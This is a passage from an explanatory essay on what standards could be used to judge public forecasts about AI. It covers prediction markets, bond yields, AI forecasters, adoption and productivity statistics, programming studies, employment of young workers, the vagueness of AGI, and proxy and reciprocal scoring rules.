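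Even in an honest, busy market, the price can differ from the average trader's belief. The economist Charles Manski showed this in 2006 with a simple model in which every trader has the same budget and stakes all of it on whichever side looks cheap. At 40 cents, a trader with 100 dollars can buy 250 contracts for the event or about 167 against it. Every contract for the event needs one against it, so 40% of the traders must be betting for the event and 60% against. We can infer little more from the price than that 40% of traders think the chance is above 40%. If those traders all put the chance at 41% and the others put it at zero, the average belief is about 16%. If they are certain the event will happen and the others all put the chance at 39%, the average is about 63%.

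Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz replied that real traders don't bet everything on a small disagreement. If traders bet cautiously, staking more when the price is further from their own belief, the price is close to their average belief, and in one standard model exactly equal to it. Cautious betting seems closer to how most people trade, so it is reasonable to read 40 cents as roughly 40% in a busy market on a question that will resolve soon.

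### Interest rates as a forecast

The bond market has far more money staked on beliefs about the next 30 years than any prediction market does. Sarma and colleagues count investment as one of the more informative signals about AI because investors put their own money at risk. Share prices are hard to use as a signal, since AI could transform the economy without making today's AI companies profitable. In work first published in January 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) instead.

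Their argument starts from why people save. If you expect to be much richer in 20 years, you have little reason to save for then, and you may want to borrow against your future income. If you expect AI to have killed everyone by then, you also have little reason to save. Either way, borrowers have to offer higher interest to persuade anyone to lend. In the standard formula,

real interest rate = ρ + γg

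where ρ measures impatience, g is the expected growth of people's spending, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth of 2% a year, the rate is 3%. If everyone were sure of 20% growth, it would be 21%. A yearly risk of extinction adds to the rate in the same way.

Nobody is sure of 20% growth, but we can use a 30-year bond to estimate how much a chance of it should matter. If p is the chance that, by the time the bond pays out, its owner is either dead or so rich that the money hardly matters to her, the bond is worth only (1 − p) as much to her as it otherwise would be. That raises its yearly yield by about −ln(1 − p)/30.

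| Chance that the payout won't matter | Rise in the 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.3 |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon when inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds yielded about 1.6%. By 2025 the yield was about 2.5%. If AI had caused the whole rise, it would imply a chance of about 24% that transformative AI was coming soon. But the Federal Reserve had raised interest rates sharply to fight inflation, and the US government was borrowing heavily, so AI probably explains only part of the rise, if any. Similar bonds yielded about 4% in early 2000, when presumably few investors were worried about superintelligence.

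In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate the effect of AI on bond yields by looking at how yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If those releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields should have risen. On average, yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. This is fairly good evidence that bond traders were not becoming more convinced at the time that transformative AI was coming, although other news arrived in the same weeks and the number of releases was modest.

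One objection to this approach is that many people expect AI to take their wages instead of making them rich, so they would save more, which pushes interest rates down. If these workers and their pension funds held enough of the bond market, rates could be low even if everyone expected AI to transform the economy. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument works best if savers expect to share in the gains.

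Bond traders may also just be wrong. Most of them think about the next few months, and few have studied AI. The three economists reply that anyone sure of this can profit by betting that long-term rates will rise. The bet pays as soon as other traders change their minds, so she doesn't need to survive until the AI arrives or need the money afterwards. But she may have to wait years for that, while paying to hold the position. Low rates therefore show that few investors with a lot of money are betting heavily on transformative AI, which is weaker than showing that it won't happen.

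Bond yields also can't be used to score most beliefs about AI. They bear on whether AI will make people vastly richer or kill them, so a 2.5% yield is consistent with the belief that AI will soon do most office work but life will go on much as before.

### AI forecasters

AI systems may soon offer a cheaper standard than any of these. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system read websites for five minutes and answered 7%, with reasons. Every day, a pollster could ask such a system her exact survey question, which no market or panel is likely to have covered.

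There is now fairly strong evidence that AI systems forecast short-range questions well. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI forecasters probably level with skilled humans on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. AI systems also held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament at the time. The author works with a company that makes AI forecasters. Earlier in the year, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), from Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, argued that the test favoured machines. ForecastBench's human scores came from a single exercise in 2024, and many of its questions were about weather, sport and financial data, where having more data helps a lot.

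Those objections matter for questions about AI, because "will AI cause most office jobs to disappear by 2040?" is much more like the questions on which AI forecasters remain unproven. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* treats AI forecasters as equal to or better than the best humans on ordinary questions. But it reports that they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen to the economy if a certain party wins an election, when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Many questions about AI are conditional because the answer depends on what governments and companies decide.

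Like LEAP's superforecasters, an AI forecaster may partly defer to others. It can read Metaculus, LEAP's reports and the market prices, so its agreement with them adds little evidence. AI forecasters may also influence market prices. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If claims like this are even partly true, AI systems already help set the market prices that people would check them against.

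## The case for adoption and economic figures

Most people care about AI because of what it may do to their work and income. A truck driver has more use for knowing whether haulage firms are hiring fewer drivers, and what they pay, than for the latest Metaculus median or METR time horizon. Government statisticians already collect figures like these without needing an AI company's permission, whereas METR had to rely on Anthropic's data to measure progress inside Anthropic. People who prefer this standard would score beliefs about AI against the share of firms that use it, output per hour worked, and employment. So far, someone who expected little change would score well on most of these figures.

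### Why capability may turn into effects slowly

The best-known version of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In a later guide to the essay, they summarize their argument as the claim that a long causal chain runs from improvements in AI to effects on society. They argue that benefits and harms arrive when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. They still expect profound effects, and compare AI to electricity.

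They divide the chain into four stages: a developer builds a model, someone turns it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations and laws change to suit it. Each stage has its own speed limit. Nearly a year after AI companies first released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose sharply when OpenAI's GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. The last stage can take much longer because many people have to act together. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though everyone can see the problems the delay causes.

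If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, benchmark scores can rise for years without showing that the public underrates AI's effects. They say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. That makes the thesis hard to test with evidence about capability, so it has to be tested with figures on use and effects.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a sceptical conclusion by arithmetic. He estimated that AI would make about 4.6% of the economy's tasks cheaper over ten years and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives the gain in productivity:

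0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% after ten years, or 0.07% a year. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues place this at the sceptical end of the research, where other estimates run as high as 1.3 percentage points a year. Acemoglu multiplies the share of tasks affected by the cost saving on those tasks, so his answer depends heavily on how many tasks AI can do. If AI made 20% of tasks 30% cheaper, the gain would be 6%, and people who trust benchmark trends expect the share of tasks to keep growing. Acemoglu also thinks that capability isn't enough, and that productivity gains require "organizational adjustment, a range of complementary investments, and improvements in worker skills" (Fortune, 2025).

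### How many firms use AI

The main official measure of AI adoption in the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, rotating through a sample of 1.2 million so that each business answers once every twelve weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 17.3% of US businesses used AI in early November 2025 and 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

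That is a rise of about 8 percentage points a year. If that pace held, half of US businesses would use AI by about the end of 2029. Over the same eleven months, the time horizon would grow about 5.5-fold on the middle of METR's three trend lines, which has a doubling time of 131 days.

Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms in early 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) reports responses to extra questions that the Bureau asked between November 2025 and January 2026, when 18% of firms used AI and the expected figure six months later was 22%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis put use in July at 22%.

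The series breaks in November 2025, when the Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". The measured share jumped from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to the wording, because hardly any firms could have started using AI in those few weeks. Among European firms that use AI, only 21% use it in production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales. Several early papers took the low American numbers as a sign that AI was spreading slowly through business, but much of that apparent slowness came from the question's wording.

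Short-term trends in the data can also be misleading. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Bureau's numbers that appeared to show AI use falling among large companies. When Willison updated the chart in November 2026, the share of businesses with 250 or more employees using AI had climbed steadily under the new question and averaged 40.7% over the last six surveys.

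Adoption figures also depend on whether one counts firms or workers, because most businesses are tiny and tiny businesses use AI less. When Bonney and colleagues weight each firm by its number of employees, the share using AI rises from 18% to 32%, close to the 35% to 40% of workers who say they use AI on the job. Before the question changed, the gap between workers and firms looked very large, and some people suspected that employees were using chatbots without their employers' knowledge. The St. Louis Fed's economists think the gap came mostly from measurement, though a firm's answer can still miss what an employee does on her own phone.

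Private surveys produce far higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 business owners who had been through the bank's training programme and are probably more ambitious than most.

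| What the survey counted | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| US firms, in producing goods or services (October 2025) | about 10% |
| US firms, in any business function (November 2025) | about 17% |
| The same question, with firms weighted by employment (winter 2025–26) | 32% |
| US workers who use AI on the job | 35–40% |
| Firms in four countries, according to senior executives | 69% |
| Small businesses that had been through Goldman Sachs' programme (August 2026) | 86% |

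Suppose a member of the public says that most companies use AI. She is wrong by a wide margin according to the Census Bureau's count, but right according to the executives' answers. Official statistics avoid AI companies' conflicts of interest, but their results still depend on what the agency chooses to count.

### What firms say they have gained

AI adoption is more common than reported results. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. One likely reason is that the executives who used AI spent little time on it. More than two-thirds used it regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

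McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, shows the same pattern. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, 40% were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own), up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to understate the results.

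The effects people expect from AI are larger than the results so far but still modest. Executives surveyed by Yotzov's team expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Employees expect it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%. Most Americans surveyed by Pew expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next two decades, so people may worry more about other workers' jobs than their own.

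A gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to see in national statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 put growth in US output per hour at an annual rate of 4.9%, two quarters after output per hour had fallen. Swings of that size come from changes in trade, hiring and inventories as well as technology. Someone who cites a single quarter as proof that AI has or hasn't arrived is mostly reading noise. Karger and colleagues also judge that the effect on the whole economy is hard to separate from ordinary fluctuations.

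### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for economic effects, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used Microsoft's internal records and public traces to find when each developer first adopted an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools.

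They studied tools that complete a line as the programmer types, agents that write code while she watches, and agents that work alone. These are the combined effects of adopting all three:

| What they counted | Multiple of the level before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 |
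| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

A 180% increase in commits went with a 30% increase in releases. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the economists count no effect on releases from agents that work alone. Without those agents, the figures are about 145% more commits and 30% more releases, so the gap is still large.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain it by bottlenecks. Somebody has to review code, decide what belongs in the next version, and launch it, and AI has done less to speed up those steps. They fit a formula to the effects of the line-completing tools. If output at one stage is multiplied by A, and the human effort at the next stage stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

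(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The line-completing tools multiplied lines of code by about 3.3. Putting that into the formula gives 1.55 for files. Putting 1.55 back in gives 1.30 for commits, and three more steps give 1.09 for releases, close to the 1.10 the economists measured. If A is infinite, A⁻³ is zero, and the same five steps still end at 1.09. By this formula, a tool that wrote unlimited code for free but helped with no other stage would raise releases by less than 10%.

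The formula is a simplification and is not presented as an established account of how software production works. Newer agents also raised commits and pull requests by much more than it predicts. This suggests that the agents help with later stages as well, and that the bottleneck is moving closer to the finished product. If AI learns to do the reviewing and launching too, the gap could close quickly.

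More software doesn't necessarily mean more use. Since mid-2025, developers have released many more new apps on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat more on Google Play. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the three, and more of them fail to attract even a small audience. People may not want the extra apps, or may not have found them yet. These figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which is a large part of the industry.

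*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their monthly pull requests within a year using AI. By the tenth month after the announcement, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times. The paper's preferred estimate, which adjusts for changes that affected everyone in the same month, is 1.46 times, and other reasonable methods give smaller effects.

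Other developers had to review all this code, and the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company didn't have to undo changes more often, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but slower damage, such as code that is hard to maintain, might not show up for years. The gain was 44% in newer code and a statistically insignificant 12% in code begun before 2022. The company had unlimited AI budgets and a lot of new code, so He's team treats its results as an upper bound on what other firms should expect.

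In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimate that AI writes 29% of the functions, or small units of code, in American Python programs, and that this has raised programmers' quarterly output of code by 3.6%. Someone who reads only the first figure could easily expect a much bigger effect on output.

### Developers' beliefs about their own speed

In early 2025, METR ran a trial that compared people's beliefs about AI with a measured result. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer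 with AI. Outside economists and machine learning experts were further off, predicting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The result of METR's original trial applies to tools that are now old. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had been in the original trial and 4% less for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out no effect.

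METR doesn't trust these numbers and thinks the real savings are probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The experiment therefore left out people and tasks with the most to gain. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder. Developers' reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps them, but it doesn't show by how much.

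From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR attributes the gap to AI making it easy to do things that weren't worth doing before. The median respondent recalled being 1.3 times as productive with AI in March 2025, even though AI slowed other developers down in a trial running at the time. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial.

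These mistakes also count against the surveys of executives. If programmers can misjudge their own tasks by about 40 percentage points, a manager who reports "no effect" on a company of thousands may be mistaken too, in either direction.

### Young workers

Employment records don't depend on anyone's memory. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to track employment by age and by how much of an occupation's work AI could do. After generative AI became widespread, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell 13% relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations were largely unaffected. In an August 2026 update, the gap had widened to 19%, though the economists found no widespread worker displacement.

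According to Karger and colleagues, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, but it wasn't linked to whether a worker's employer had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young people, we would expect firms that use it to have cut back more than firms that don't. The Danish result suggests that something else explains at least part of the fall. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, for example, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared.

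The Danish test isn't decisive either. A firm that hasn't adopted AI may still put off hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them, and Danish employers may behave differently from American ones. Karger's group also cites work showing that employment has lagged in the American sectors most exposed to AI, but wages there haven't fallen. The evidence therefore conflicts with the belief that AI has already put large numbers of people out of work. It is reasonable to believe, though unproven, that AI has made it harder for young people to start in some occupations.

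### What flat figures can hide

Supporters of this standard often cite electricity, but its history also shows that weak economic figures don't rule out a large change. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and didn't reach about half until around 1920.

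Factories had used a steam engine to turn a long shaft that drove every machine through belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with one big electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which saved some fuel. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Machines could then stand in the order the work required, in cheaper single-storey buildings. In the 1920s, productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 5% a year. Judged by productivity figures, a 1905 prediction that electricity would transform factories would have looked wrong for more than a decade.

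Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a general explanation in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). A firm that adopts a powerful new technology has to spend time redesigning jobs and training people. Statisticians count those hours but don't count the new know-how as output, so measured productivity dips at first. Later the know-how helps the firm produce more, and measured productivity rises, so its graph looks like a J.

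Suppose two firms each have 100 workers who produce 100 units a year. Both assign five workers to reorganise the firm around AI for two years. At one firm this eventually raises everyone's output by 15%, and at the other it achieves nothing.

| Year | Output where the reorganisation works | Output where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 95 | 95 |
| 2 | 95 | 95 |
| 3 | 115 | 100 |

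The firms' figures for the first two years are identical, so they can't show which firm was right to invest. Similarly, a national economy with flat productivity may be about to grow quickly or may be wasting its money. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the hidden investment that went with computers would have put American productivity about 16% above the official level at the end of 2017.

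The J-curve makes it too easy to excuse disappointing figures. We remember electricity because it succeeded, but some promised gains never arrive. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and decades later people still pay ordinary electricity bills. An optimist who appeals to the J-curve should therefore say when the rise will start and what would show that it isn't coming.

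AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because a company doesn't need a new building to use it, and AI agents could do some of the reorganising. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the barriers lie outside the AI, in laws, institutions and habits, so better models don't remove them. The evidence from programming partly supports each side. The company in the study by He and colleagues got round a shortage of human reviewers within months by handing reviews to AI. That is much faster than electrification, but gains in the company's older code stayed small.

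### Revenue

AI companies' revenue has grown far faster than the productivity figures suggest. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its current pace extended over a year, passed $20 billion in 2025, and The Business Times reported that it had passed $40 billion by August 2026. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. This spending is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is useless to customers.

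National figures can stay flat despite this growth. These revenues total about $105 billion, or a third of 1% of US economic output, and some of that comes from sales abroad. Revenue also doesn't measure how much customers benefit. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. The tool may still be worth the price, since $856 is a small part of an engineer's monthly salary, but a 20-fold rise in spending doesn't mean a 20-fold rise in output. Businesses can cancel a subscription much more easily than a factory owner could take out his electric motors, so whether they keep paying once the mandates and experiments end will be better evidence of AI's value than how fast they signed up.

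## The case that no standard exists before the outcome

Benchmark trends, expert medians, market prices and adoption figures are all substitutes for an outcome that nobody knows yet. Some people think none of them is an adequate substitute, so a poll about AI's future can't show that the public is right or wrong. One reason they give is that only events can check a forecast. Another is that questions such as "when will AGI arrive?" are too vague for any event to settle. A third, argued by some philosophers, is that the same evidence can support several reasonable probabilities, so there is no single correct number to compare the public's answer with.

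### Waiting for the outcome

The case for waiting is that every stand-in for the outcome is either a forecast or needs one to turn it into a probability. LEAP's median expert gives AGI roughly a 40% chance by 2050. To trust that number enough to score the public against it, we would normally look at how the same people's earlier forecasts on such questions turned out, but there aren't any. We could check the panel against a second panel, but the second would need checking too, whereas an outcome would not, because it isn't anyone's opinion.

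Relying on the best available expert can also go badly wrong. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that people who hoped to get power from transforming atoms were talking moonshine. Enrico Fermi's team ran the first nuclear reactor in December 1942. A member of the public who had picked up the idea of atomic power from an H. G. Wells novel would have scored badly against Rutherford's view. A pollster in 1934 would have had little reason to suspect that Rutherford was wrong, though one mistake chosen with hindsight doesn't show how often experts are wrong.

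Sarma and colleagues explain why AGI is an especially hard case. It would happen once and, by their definition, hasn't happened yet, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Some forecasters have good records on precise, short-term questions, such as whether an AI system will score above 90% on a named test by a given date, but nobody has shown that this skill carries over to vague questions about the distant future. Citing Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), Sarma's group also sees no empirical basis for deciding whether AI researchers' views or superforecasters' should count for more. They rate predictions of a specific year among the least robust signals about AGI, though they consider the general shift towards earlier dates robust.

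Language models did most of the drafting of that RAND review, so its claims are worth checking against their sources, and one of them rests on an error. The review cites Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about AI, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from other people's. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this result came from misreading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used recorded how each prediction was reached, in particular whether it rested on authority, and not who was an expert, so Ray Kurzweil and several other people appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

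Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who made them. Among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, half of the predictions were for more than 75 years away, compared with 23% among AI researchers and 8% among researchers working on AGI. The data are sparse, and the difference between groups doesn't show which group is right. The review's point about missing track records doesn't depend on this finding.

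Waiting for the outcome will also provide only limited evidence about whose forecast was better. If AGI arrives by 2050, that will be modest evidence in favour of a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance over one who gave it 40%, and because AGI can arrive for the first time only once, no later cases will add to that evidence. Even the outcome therefore can't provide a calibration record for forecasts of AGI itself.

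The outcome may also depend on what people believed. Gordon Moore observed in the 1960s that the number of transistors on a chip was growing at a regular pace, and chipmakers later planned around that pace because they expected competitors to keep to it. Moore called the trend more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A belief can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If most Americans expect AI to destroy jobs and therefore elect politicians who restrict it, the jobs may survive, and statisticians in 2044 will record that the public was wrong, even though its belief may have been a reasonable forecast of what would happen without the restrictions.

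### Questions that no event can settle

We can know everything about a change and still be unable to say when it happened. Historians have two centuries of evidence about the Industrial Revolution, yet T. S. Ashton's history begins it in 1760 and Eric Hobsbawm dated its start to the 1780s. More factory records wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the two men were partly choosing what to call a revolution. People who think AGI is the same kind of question say that the forecast "AGI by 2035" will never have an outcome to be scored against.

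AI's uneven abilities make it plausible that no standard exists before the outcome. A system might write software like an expert and fail at elementary reasoning about physical objects. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is left in the other 20%. There is no agreed way to combine results across domains. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers said AGI already exists. They had presumably seen much the same systems as the researchers who disagreed.

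If a term is vague enough, two people with different forecasts may not disagree. One person may give "AGI by 2030" a 70% chance, meaning a chatbot that can handle most office tasks, while another gives it 5%, meaning a machine that could also run the office. Both could be right, and no expert median can show which of them has underrated AI.

The usual remedy is a definition, which sometimes works very well. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to predict that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997 (Gruetzemacher, Dorner et al., 2020, *Forecasting AI Progress*). In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Unlike chess, "machine intelligence", the target of most early forecasts about AI, has no rating scale or undisputed winner.

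AGI can have a definition too. Sarma's group argue that "performs all tasks at the level of a human expert" is coherent however uneven the progress towards it, because a system doesn't meet the definition until it can do the last task. But a definition can easily shift, even within one article. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's article on LEAP's AGI forecast required a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while a footnote described the target as outperforming top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Top human performance is much harder to beat than the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" is easier than "every". A reader who wants to know whether she is too sceptical about AGI would have to choose which definition to use.

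The complaint about vagueness is fair for many polls, but it applies only to particular questions. It gives us no reason to doubt that "a chess program will beat the world champion by 1997" had an outcome, or that "an AI system will score above 90% on this test by December" has one.

### More than one reasonable probability

Even when the question is perfectly clear, philosophers disagree about whether a given body of evidence supports just one probability. Those who accept uniqueness think it supports at most one. Permissivists think two people with exactly the same evidence can reasonably hold different beliefs.

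Roger White defended uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005) with an argument about a pill. If the evidence in a court case permitted both the belief that the defendant is guilty and the belief that he is innocent, someone who took a pill that produced one of these beliefs at random would end up with a reasonable belief. Someone who spent weeks on the evidence could do no better. White thinks it absurd that carefully weighing the evidence should have no advantage over a random pill. If he is right, the evidence can't permit both beliefs.

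Miriam Schoenfield answered in *Permission to Believe* (2014) that people weigh evidence by different standards. One person may give more weight to simple explanations and another to past experience. Each thinks her own standards are the more reliable guide to the truth, so she has a good reason to refuse the pill. Someone who gives an AI milestone a 30% chance, for example, expects no excess loss from staying at 30%. If she let a coin choose between 30% and 80%, she would expect an average excess loss of half of (0.8 − 0.3)², or about 0.13.

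White's side can reply that her confidence looks odd once she admits that the other person's standards are just as reasonable. If she had grown up with those standards, she would now defend 80% just as confidently. Schoenfield responds that everybody has to reason from some standards, and nobody can check standards without relying on some. Philosophers haven't settled this.

Probability theory shows how such a difference can arise without anyone making a mistake in reasoning. Suppose two people start with different chances for the same milestone, 10% and 50%. They then see the same evidence and agree about how strong it is, meaning how many times more likely it would be if the milestone were coming than if it weren't. Both update exactly as the rules of probability require:

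| Strength of the shared evidence | Started at 10% | Started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% |
| 4 times as likely if the milestone is coming | 31% | 80% |
| 100 times as likely | 92% | 99% |

Starting points matter a lot when the evidence is moderate but hardly at all when it is strong, which is why two people who disagreed about a new drug can agree after a few large trials. The middle row is close to LEAP's quartiles, 30% and 81%, on whether AI would help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. That doesn't prove the experts differ because of their starting points, but Sarma's team report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

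For anyone scoring the public, permissivism replaces the single correct probability with a range. If 31% and 80% are the ends of the reasonable range, neither a person at 35% nor one at 50% has made an error. A person at 2% is still wrong, with a squared error of at least (0.31 − 0.02)², or about 0.08. So permissivism rules out most fine-grained verdicts but still allows coarse ones. Only an extreme version, which allows any starting point as long as the person's probabilities are consistent with one another, would count 2% as reasonable.

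Even if the evidence about AI supports exactly one probability, as Uniqueness holds, nobody has a procedure for calculating it. A pollster would have to estimate it with a panel or a trend line, so she would still be scoring the public against a substitute.

### Scoring people without an outcome

Because of these problems, economists and psychologists have invented scoring methods that don't use an outcome. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) explains that forecasting tournaments work because people find out how they did, but that this feedback comes too slowly for extreme, long-range risks. The paper proposes adding measures of how well forecasters predict one another's judgments.

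#### Proxy scoring

The simplest method is to pick a proxy for the outcome, such as a crowd's average forecast, and score each person by the squared distance from it. This formalises what people already do when they score the public against experts. Jens Witkowski and colleagues showed in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) that the method is legitimate if the proxy is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero. The proxy doesn't have to be accurate.

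Suppose the right probability is 30%, and the proxy is equally likely to come out at 20% or 40%. Someone who says 30% is 10 points away in both cases, for an average squared error of 0.01. Someone who says 50% is 30 points away half the time and 10 points away the other half, for an average of 0.05. The better forecaster still gets the lower error, and the gap of 0.04 is exactly the excess loss from believing 50% when 30% is right. When the proxy is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given amount, its error raises everyone's average equally.

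Now suppose the proxy is biased and comes out at 40% or 60%. The person who says 30% averages 0.05 and the person who says 50% averages 0.01, so the ranking reverses. We can't tell from the scores that the proxy is biased. To find out, we would need to know the right probability or wait for many outcomes.

#### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, use other forecasters' predictions as the proxy. They split people with strong records into two groups that can't communicate, ask everyone the same questions, and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other group's median. Forecasters don't know what the other group will say, but they know its members are skilled and working on the same problem, so their best guess at the other group's answer is usually their best guess at the truth.

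People rewarded for matching each other may agree on something easier than the truth. Karger's group imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these outcomes is stable because nobody gains by changing her answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three will do the serious work whatever the others do, the others have to do it too if they want to match her.

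The first test was a randomised experiment with 1,284 people recruited online in June 2021. They forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers told one group that prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, and a second that prizes would go to those closest to a panel of superforecasters. They entered a third group in a random draw for prizes. The table shows each group's median error, scaled so that lower is better and the random-draw group's average is zero.

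| Group | Median error |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters | −0.87 |
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 |
| Paid for matching the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Random draw | −0.34 |

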